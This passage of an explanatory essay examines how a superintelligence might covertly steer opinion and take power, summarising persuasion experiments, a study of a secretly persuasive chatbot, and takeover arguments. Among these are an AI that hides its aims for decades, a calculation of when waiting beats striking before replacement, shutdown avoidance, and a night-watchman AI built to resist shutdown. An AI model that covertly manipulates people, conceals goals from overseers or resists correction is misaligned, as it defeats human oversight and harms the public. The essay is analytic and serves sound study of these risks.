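Suppose opinion starts at the baseline, the nudge is 0.2 points a year, and r is 0.02. In the first year nothing pulls opinion back, so it moves the full 0.2 points. The pull strengthens as the gap widens, and opinion stops moving when r(x − b) equals u. The lasting shift is therefore u/r, or 10 points, and opinion gets halfway there in about 34 years. If the ruler stopped nudging, half of whatever shift had built up would disappear in the next 34 years. A negative nudge would turn people against space at the same rate.

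However, people who grow up after the shift has begun may see the new state of opinion as normal. If the baseline keeps pace with opinion, the pull disappears, and opinion moves 20 points in a century and keeps going until it nears the end of the scale. If the baseline catches up only every 25 years, when a new generation takes over, the shift is slower but still has no natural limit.

| What happens to the baseline | Shift after 25 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
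|---|---|---|---|
| It never moves | 4 points | 9 points | 10 points |
| It catches up every 25 years | 4 points | 16 points | 32 points |
| It always keeps pace | 5 points | 20 points | 40 points |

The three cases look much alike for the first 25 years. After that, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the baseline moves. Inglehart's view of generational change suggests that it often would, but some baselines probably wouldn't. Parents' love for their children has survived every ideology so far, and a religion with an old scripture can keep returning to it. A ruler would find it easier to move opinions without such an anchor, which may include opinions about Mars.

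The model assumes that people never resist, which is plausible only while the nudges are too small for them to notice.

### Are societies too unpredictable to steer?

Even a superintelligence that nudged civilisation patiently might not know where it would end up. Nobody in 1900 foresaw the world of 2000, and wars, inventions and new religions have wrecked most long-range plans. More intelligence might not help much, because tiny causes can have enormous effects.

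But steering doesn't require a long forecast. A sailor can't predict three weeks of gusts, but she reaches port by repeatedly checking her position and correcting her course. A ruler could do the same with opinion. Suppose unpredictable events move opinion up or down by about half a point a year, and nothing pulls it back. After a century, it will typically have moved about 5 points in a direction nobody could have predicted. Now suppose the ruler measures opinion every year and removes a tenth of the gap between opinion and its target. Opinion will then stay within about 1.1 points of the target in a typical year, for as long as the ruler keeps doing this. The usual correction is only about a tenth of a point, smaller than the nudge in the drift model.

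The measurements don't have to be very accurate. If each annual survey is typically off by 2 points in a random direction, the usual distance from the target rises only from 1.1 points to 1.2. The ruler does have to know which way a nudge will push people, at least for the next year or so, but that is much easier to know than the state of the world in 2300.

The reply works less well against rivals. Suppose one ruler wants opinion at 40 and another wants it at 60, and each removes a tenth of its own gap every year. Opinion will settle at 50, where their yearly pushes of one point cancel out. If the first ruler changed its target by 10 points, opinion would move by only 5, so neither really controls it. The public is still influenced when rulers compete, however. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a paper on language models that compete for audiences, warns of a society where such systems increasingly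 shape what people prefer.

Small nudges would also be slow to correct large shocks. If a revolution moved opinion by 20 points in a year, nudges of 0.2 points a year would take a century to undo it. The ruler could push harder, but then people would be more likely to notice. It could not reverse some events at all, such as a nuclear war or the launch of a stronger rival, so it would have to prevent them.

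The most persistent difficulty is that a ruler can correct only what it can measure. Random errors in a survey largely cancel out over the years, but a constant error doesn't. If the survey always reads 5 points too high, the ruler will hold opinion 5 points below its target and never find out. This matters little for a ruler that wants to keep people on Earth, because it can count rocket launches, but much more for one that wants people to be wise or to flourish, which are harder to measure. Kanwal and Tran point out that an AI can't observe preferences directly but must infer them from what people do and say, and that the way someone asks a question partly shapes the answer. A kindly ruler that judged people's lives by their satisfaction, while also shaping what satisfied them, could record high satisfaction for centuries and still be wrong about how well they were living.

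## How far do today's AI systems change what people believe and do?

One conversation with a chatbot can move people's political opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, but most of the shift disappears within months. A chatbot that secretly tried to persuade people over eight weeks of ordinary use moved them by only about one point. Researchers can vary which chatbot people use but not how they are raised, so these experiments bear mainly on two of the five ways to steer, information and advice.

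### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated it again. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written in advance.

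Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, mattered more, making a model up to 51% more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would shift someone's opinion most, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

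Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Personalisation added less than half a point on average, although the models had little information about each person beyond their opinion, their reasons for it and a few facts such as age and party.

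Models tended to be more persuasive but less accurate when they made more checkable claims. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot designed for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those initially opposed by 26.5. About 30% of its claims would be false, by their estimate. But the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. A ruler with enough true material might therefore not need to lie to persuade people.

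Elections should be a harder test, because many voters have already decided. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates in three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the main results for people who opposed the chatbot's candidate.

| Election | Participants | Shift towards the chatbot's candidate, out of 100 |
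|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters, 1.5 among likely Harris voters |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The shift among Trump voters was about four times as large as the effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. In Canada, a chatbot that argued for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 when instructed to avoid facts. These figures are for stated intentions, and the participants knew they were talking to an AI. Vargiu and Nai also point out that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages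 and can ignore any of them.

Chatbots can now persuade people better than expert human persuaders can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters returned after training with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they still lost by about 4 points. In a separate test, professional fundraisers persuaded people to give about 7p more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group gave, while the AI persuaded people to give 21p more.

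The AI's advantage came from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the retrained debaters. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How much they suspected the other side of lying barely correlated with how many of its claims were false.

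### Secret persuasion in ordinary use

The people in these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. A hidden ruler would usually have to wait for a subject to come up, and then persuade people without being obvious. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it.

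After four weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The second group kept the ordinary assistant. The third also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

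Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by roughly one point on a 100-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while the single open conversation moved it by roughly twelve (0.36 standard deviations). In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points. The secret campaign would have changed it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

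One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw an argument about it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings to raise it. The arguments also had little effect on the users who did see them. Users whose habits gave the assistant the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. A typical secret argument was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

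The assistant could persuade people when they discussed a subject with it properly. In an earlier test on the same service, Velez and colleagues paid users to talk to it about social media, and secretly told it to take a positive view with some of them. Those users' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

The secrecy was also imperfect, as users with the secretly persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. Such suspicion can weaken persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists and persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

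This is the best evidence so far that a company could not easily change its users' politics by slipping a line into a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about more determined efforts, because the models had no special training in persuasion and were instructed to be restrained, and the users knew they were in a study. The experiment also covered only one issue and one channel. A ruler that also influenced the news could make people want to discuss basic income.

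### How long the shifts last

Several teams questioned their participants again later.

| What the AI argued for | Time since the conversation | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|
| A positive view of social media | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| Positions on political issues in the UK (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Harris or Trump | More than 1 month | About a third |
| Positions on UK policy, in the contest with human experts | 5–10 months | About 14% |

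The rows come from different experiments, so they do not track a single effect over time, but less of the effect remained after longer gaps. In the last row, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and by then the human experts' effect was too small to detect. The AI also succeeded at raising money, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The figure for the American election is less certain than the others. Lin and colleagues calculated it by checking whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still the furthest from where they began. If everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their old opinion, the share would be about a quarter. When they compared the two groups of voters directly at the follow-up, most of the differences were too small to be sure of.

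Opinions that revert this quickly would be hard to change permanently. The drift model assumed that only 2% of a shift fades each year, so it greatly overstates how far this kind of persuasion could move opinions over time, unless people's idea of what is normal also changes.

Repetition might offset the fading, but there is little evidence on this. Velez and colleagues asked users about basic income every week and saw no sign that the effect was growing. Most other studies of repeated use are shorter. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked an AI for advice every day for five days. It found that personalised models changed people's habits in seeking advice and sharing information about themselves, but not necessarily their opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgement were still present after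 14 days, which is short compared with how long people can hold moral values.

### Writing assistants, and whether people are becoming more alike

A writing assistant can influence users' views on a subject they have already chosen to write about. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. The suggestions changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

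*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments with 2,582 people that found the same kind of shift on topics including the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. If that holds up, labelling AI may not be enough to protect people from its influence.

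An AI assistant can also misrepresent people's opinions without changing them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI turned each view into a paragraph. When asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, participants changed it only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. A member of parliament who received letters written this way would be reading the AI's version of her constituents' opinions.

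If millions of people used the same assistant, its habits could make them more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites several studies in which AI help made people's writing, ideas and cultural style more similar. These studies looked at what people produce, and people who write alike may still disagree. But the experiments with biased assistants suggest that opinions could converge too.

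People may also pick up an AI's errors of judgement. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased over time. People have little reason to defend an opinion about strangers' faces, so they would probably switch less often on abortion or religion.

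### What people already hand over

Outside experiments, hardly anybody asks a chatbot to change their politics, but many people ask it what to do. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations to estimate how often this might go wrong. They looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrated with the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

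- Reality distortion gives the person false beliefs, for example that the forest is only scrubland.
- Value judgement distortion replaces the person's values, for example by pressing someone who cares about the forest to put economic needs first.
- Action distortion leads to acts that don't express the person's values, for example when an AI drafts a public comment that misstates their position.

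The researchers could not see what people truly believed or valued, so they mostly assessed each conversation's potential for distortion. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a wrong statistic would count as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot would count as severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly loose standard when there are only four levels.

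About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had written. They found distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100 and distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always return to tell the chatbot. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with under 1% of those about software.

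Reality distortion most often came from flattery. The AI agreed with something the user already believed, such as that colleagues were spying on them, and the belief grew as the conversation went on. This is almost the reverse of steering, because the AI follows the user's belief. But it may be hard to train away, since users rate such conversations above average. Developers also train new models using AIs that judge replies, and Sharma and colleagues found that even a judge trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more distorting one. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share with at least moderate potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

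In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, most of whom used chatbots every day. They most often reported feeling more able to shape their own future. One business owner asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It said it would make one, but failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her escape from a religious cult.

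People with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. One woman, who had lost a parent and felt cut off from her friends, called her chatbot her "big sister". Sharma and colleagues also found more potential for distortion among vulnerable and dependent users. An AI adviser may therefore have the most influence over people with few other advisers.

Many of the 51 participants also had doubts. One man noticed that he wanted to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum, and worried that he was "getting dumb". Although participants felt more capable in their own lives, they generally did not feel more able to influence government, the job market or AI itself. People under a ruler that left private life alone might feel much the same, but many people in ordinary democracies feel that way too. The study was small, and Google, which sells a chatbot, funded it. It also measured how capable people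 felt, which may differ from how capable they had become.

### From chatbots to a superintelligence

The trend in model size is a poor guide to how persuasive a superintelligence would be. If every tenfold increase in computing power kept adding 1.6 points to the effect of a short conversation, a millionfold increase would add about 10 points. That would make an AI a very effective campaigner, but it would still leave most people's opinions roughly where they were. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasion among the models that large companies had post-trained in their own ways, and they noted that there may be a hard limit to how far anyone can persuade people. On the other hand, a superintelligence would be more than a larger chatbot, because it would be much better at planning and at understanding people.

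Today's chatbots seem to persuade people by supplying more facts faster, so their success is little evidence of what a deeper understanding of people could achieve. The weak results for personalisation do not settle this either, because knowing someone's age, party and opinion on one issue is very different from having talked to them every day since they were six.

After each experiment, the participants went back to friends, families and newspapers that the chatbot had not influenced, which may be one reason their opinions drifted back. If everyone had the same AI adviser, their friends' opinions would have shifted in the same direction, which might keep their own from drifting back. But the experiments also made persuasion easier than it would be in a world with several powerful AIs, because each person heard from only one advocate and nobody argued against it.

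Velez and colleagues only just detected a one-point shift by comparing people who had the secretly persuasive assistant with people who did not. No experiment of this kind could measure the influence of a system that everyone uses, because there would be no comparison group if everyone had grown up with it.

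## How could such an order come about?

A superintelligence could gain power patiently and in secret, people could lose power to AI without anyone planning it, or people could hand power over on purpose. All three would require AI with far more influence than the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, which could only talk. None of them has happened, so the case for each relies on argument, some history and a few mathematical models. The three cases have different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

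### An AI that waits

Most accounts of an AI takeover describe a quick one. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy argues that a hostile AI might do better to wait. It would not age, so it might lose little by delaying for decades. Meanwhile it could earn people's trust and become part of the power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains they depend on. It could also gradually change the advice governments receive and how they spend money. By the time it was ready to take over openly, people would no longer be able to resist.

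Yampolskiy's AI is preparing to strike, but it might never need to. If it already got the outcomes it preferred, an open attack would add risk and gain it nothing. The argument for patient rule has five premises:

1. Developers build an AI that plans far better than people and has lasting goals that they did not intend.
2. Power over people would help it to achieve those goals.
3. It would seek that power even at great cost to people.
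4. It could hide its aims for years.
5. Waiting would improve its chances by more than the risk of discovery or defeat reduced them.

Immortality does not guarantee the fifth premise. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of success if it acts now and a 99% chance if it waits 30 years and nobody discovers it, replaces it or builds a stronger rival in that time. Let h be the chance that at least one of these happens in any one year. Waiting is better only if 0.99 × (1 − h)^30 is greater than 0.5, which requires h to be below about 2%, so patience makes more sense for an AI that is already secure. Developers now replace their leading models within months. An AI facing replacement that soon would have to act quickly or ensure that its successors shared its goals, and either would give people a chance to catch it.

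Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has established the third premise. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. Money helps whether someone wants to travel or found a library, and power would likewise help AIs with very different goals. Bostrom inferred from this in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means. Thorstad replies that this doesn't follow. Money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

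The case for a takeover depends on an even stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some of these means so far that humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power if they succeeded.

One argument for this claim is that developers will fail to give AIs the right goals. Thorstad agrees that developers will probably make mistakes, but an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care about something else so much that nothing could outweigh it. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave the right moral reasons. He thinks that systems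 trained on so much human writing are unlikely to misunderstand instructions so badly.

However, a chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what an AI would do with real power. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them. An AI can also understand morality without acting on it. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to manipulate its most vulnerable users because doing so got it better ratings.

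The other argument for the claim is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. They defined the power that an agent has in state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is the average over the goals the agent might have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about the future. An agent therefore has power if it is well placed to achieve whatever goal it turns out to have. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent has at least as much power in a state that offers more options. They concluded that agents will tend to avoid being shut down, since shutdown leaves no options.

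Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with nine states, and can stay in any of them. If someone assigns ten different rewards at random to shutdown and the nine states, the best state will be in the room nine times out of ten. In those cases, an agent that cares enough about the future will choose the room.

Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and the room still has nine, the best state will be in Dreamland 91% of the time. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would go there. So either developers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or counting states is weak evidence of what a real agent would do. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, because an agent gets its goals from training rather than at random. A decent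 person is unlikely to harm an old lady who is crossing the street, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how an AI adviser can gain control, concedes that the theorems get their generality from the range of goals they assume, and makes its case without the theorems.

Thorstad exposes a gap in the argument for takeover, but he does not show that advanced AI would be safe. His objection is also weaker against subtle rule than against catastrophe. A bank robber knows that he is hurting people, but an AI that kept everyone healthy, rich and busy while making their most important decisions for them might not think it was hurting anyone. To hold back, it would have to value people's right to decide as well as their welfare. Even well-meaning people sometimes fail to do that, as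 when a chair arranges the order of votes for everyone's good.

### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI sought power. It argues that the economy, culture and the state have served people fairly well partly because people can influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. All three have also needed people's work and thought, so they have had to meet people's needs reasonably well. If AI replaces people, both their deliberate influence and these systems' dependence on them weaken. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

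The economy is the simplest case. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century. Businesses sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because someone needs their work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose to those that didn't. People might also stop learning skills they expected AI to make useless, which would make them easier to replace.

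People might still grow richer, from shares or government payments. But suppose people once received all the income in the economy, and their income then doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold. They would receive 2% of the total. They could buy more than before, but they would have little influence on what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

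Ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear too, which has limited the harm ideas can do. This limit would not apply to ideas that AIs could invent and pass to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 later took on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

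States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people could refuse orders. A government would have much less reason to listen to its citizens if it got its revenue from taxing AI companies and used machines for policing, and it would also be easier for a few people to seize.

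Losses in one of these areas would spread to the others. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and winning over the public. More favourable laws would then let them replace more workers. A government that relied on those companies for revenue would hesitate to regulate them, and citizens who got their news and much of their companionship from AI might find it harder to organise. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar danger in the workplace. If people who use AI outcompete those who don't, but produce work that no longer reflects human values, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want.

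The total loss of influence depends on how strongly losses in different areas reinforce one another. Suppose that each point of influence people lose in one area makes them lose k points elsewhere, and that those losses have the same effect in turn. If k is below 1, an initial loss of 10 points grows to 10/(1 − k) points in total, which is 20 points when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that k is above zero, but they don't establish that it is anywhere near 1.

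In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes one way the process could sustain itself. Governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow problems. Each crisis takes experts away from prevention and makes human deliberation look too slow, so officials delegate more to AI. Eventually nobody has the skill to challenge its recommendations, although elections continue and representatives still approve what the AI proposes. In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to govern declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard safeguards. These estimates depend on assumptions about a kind of society that nobody has observed.

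Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the people in such scenarios hardly react. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. In the simple model, resistance would lower k and could even make it negative. If k were −0.5, a loss of 10 points would shrink to about 7.

Jedlička gives historical examples of resistance. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development, tried to poison AI training data, and gone on strike for rules on AI's use in creative work. Many of the workers whom AI threatens today are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. Countries would also change at different speeds. The European Union has a tradition of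 protecting workers, for example, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over its economy. Jedlička even suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could cause a "social singularity", an upheaval large enough to prevent anyone from building it.

This objection is strong against the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline, but weaker against the idea that people would lose influence if nobody needed them. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacked. He also notes that a superintelligence might foresee unrest and steer it. Some of his examples depend on people being needed, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to end. A strike, for instance, works because the employer needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore probably be most effective early, before AI had replaced most workers, but the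 danger would also be hardest to see then.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect those who resist replacing people to lose out eventually to those who don't. That is plausible for companies in a competitive market but less certain for countries. A country that was slower to replace people might survive for a long time if nuclear weapons, alliances or treaties protected it, and its people would keep their influence.

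People could lose their influence in this way without any ruler gaining it. But if the AIs that ran ministries, banks and newspapers were all copies of one model, they might work towards the same outcomes without conspiring. An AI with its own goals could also take advantage of the situation, and it would need much less patience than Yampolskiy's AI because people would already depend on AI.

### Choosing to hand over

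People might also put AI in charge deliberately. Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs*. In a trust-handoff, people let AIs become so powerful that the AIs could take over if they tried, and trust them not to. In a decision-handoff, people let AIs make the important decisions, even if a human still formally approves them.

Kokotajlo compares a decision-handoff to a child king who lets a grand vizier run his kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario co-written by Kokotajlo, American superintelligences negotiate a complicated treaty with their Chinese counterparts. A human committee could reject the treaty. But whenever its members objected in the past, the AIs patiently explained why they were wrong, and the members eventually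 agreed, so they no longer object.

People could hand over trust to an AI long before they hand over decisions. They would still give the orders, but the AI would already be strong enough to disobey. People might also trust an AI without wanting it to decide. A charity's board might believe that a candidate for chief executive would always be honest and obedient, yet reject her because she likes risk more than they do. Kokotajlo expects companies and governments to hand over trust too early, while AIs may still be dangerous, and to hand over decisions too late, when human approval mostly causes delay.

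One commenter found these terms imprecise. A company's employees could ruin it if they all acted together, but it would be odd to say that the shareholders had therefore handed them trust. If trust-handoff includes every arrangement in which all the AIs together could win, even a careful system of rival AIs that watch one another would qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish reckless plans from careful ones. Kokotajlo accepted that the comparison was a problem.

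Another commenter asked about a president who makes all the decisions but relies on an AI for briefings. The AI would meet the test for control if it could always write a briefing that persuaded the president to make the decision it preferred.

### The case for wiser rulers

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) opens *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* with Calvin's defence of Asimov's Machines, and argues that people should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with a rapidly changing world. If Thorstad is right that advanced AIs will learn a good deal of morality from their training, a secret grab for power becomes less likely and this kind of handoff becomes more attractive.

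The AIs in this proposal would be free to change their values after careful moral reasoning. Almost every past society did things that later generations found appalling, so ours is probably making serious mistakes too. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we may be wrong to neglect suffering among wild animals, and that people may go on to neglect vast numbers of conscious digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog also guesses that a future based on a fair compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future not guided by moral reasoning would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the value of the best.

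The handoff of power to AIs would come only after strong evidence that they weren't scheming. They would need stable preferences, skill in philosophy, openness to new arguments and far more intelligence than people. They would have to prove themselves in smaller jobs first, such as running a company. The change could happen gradually if governments gave AIs political rights, since AIs might become so numerous that they made nearly all the decisions.

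Bentham's Bulldog answers several objections to handing decisions to AIs. People already hand decisions to elected representatives, and they could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. To guard against a power grab, governments could require leading AIs from several companies to agree on a plan before carrying it out. But people should not keep a veto for ever, because that would be like letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion.

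An AI's moral judgment is harder to check than Carlsen's chess. A beginner who doubts Carlsen can watch him win, but nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check an AI against. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether the AIs are good at philosophy, and then asking the AIs whether their moral conclusions are objectively true. But philosophers disagree about many of the hardest moral questions, and a brilliant philosopher can still be wrong. If an AI reached a shocking moral conclusion, people might have no way to tell whether it was right.

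Making the handoff reversible also creates a problem for the proposal. Bentham's Bulldog wants people to have a legal way to take back power, at least if the handoff comes early, but expects the AIs to do much of their good by correcting moral errors that people don't want to correct. People would be most likely to take back power in those cases.

### Would the AIs hand it back?

A handoff might be temporary even if people never asked for their power back. The AIs might conclude that the handoff had been a mistake, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger that prompted it was smaller than it had seemed. They might finish a limited task, such as defeating a hostile superintelligence, and then give up power. They might find that they could go further only by making themselves more intelligent, and that they couldn't be sure of remaining trustworthy if they did.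 Even an AI with otherwise bad values might be honest enough to report the problem and step down.

To govern themselves again, people would need to have kept the necessary skills. Parliaments and ministries might formally continue to exist while the people in them forgot how to do the work. Reviewing an AI's plan for a pension system takes less skill than designing one, and people learn to judge such plans partly by making their own. They would have less reason to keep practising the better the AIs governed.

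A more basic weakness is that the possibility of a handback offers no protection against an AI that wants to stay in power. People have relatively little need to fear an AI that would give up power willingly.

### A night watchman

A more limited proposal would give an AI only the job of keeping the peace. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) names its artificial superintelligence (ASI) after the "night-watchman state", which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman imagines that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, that war is possible, and that developers have largely solved alignment. The two countries could then agree to build one AI that would stop invasions, large biological attacks and any rival superintelligence that might overpower it. For example, if Russia prepared to invade Poland,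 the watchman would first warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone.

It would leave ordinary crime to national governments and, unlike Goertzel's Nanny, would have no duty to abolish disease or poverty. It would have to resist being shut down, except through a procedure its founders had agreed in advance. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus. It would also stop anyone from claiming large parts of space too early. Neyman compares such a claim to a treaty in 1700 in which England traded its parts of Canada for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth, without any signatory knowing what they were giving up.

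Several commenters objected that an AI with a monopoly on force would be close to a world dictatorship, whatever its instructions. Others pointed out that "peace" is vague. If China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, would that be an invasion? If a government began to massacre a minority, could another country intervene? Neyman proposes settling the foreseeable disputes in the founding agreement and creating a court, or a procedure for the AI to follow, to resolve the rest.

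A subtler problem is that banning war changes every negotiation. Countries bargain partly according to what would happen if talks failed, and the watchman would need rules for that. Suppose two countries can share resources worth 100 if they agree, but the rule gives the first country 50 and the second 10 if they don't. An agreement would create an extra 40, and if they split it equally, they would end up with 70 and 30. If the rule instead gave the first country 10 and the second 50, they would end up with 30 and 70. So whoever chose the rule would largely determine who got what, without taking part in the negotiation or forcing anyone to sign.

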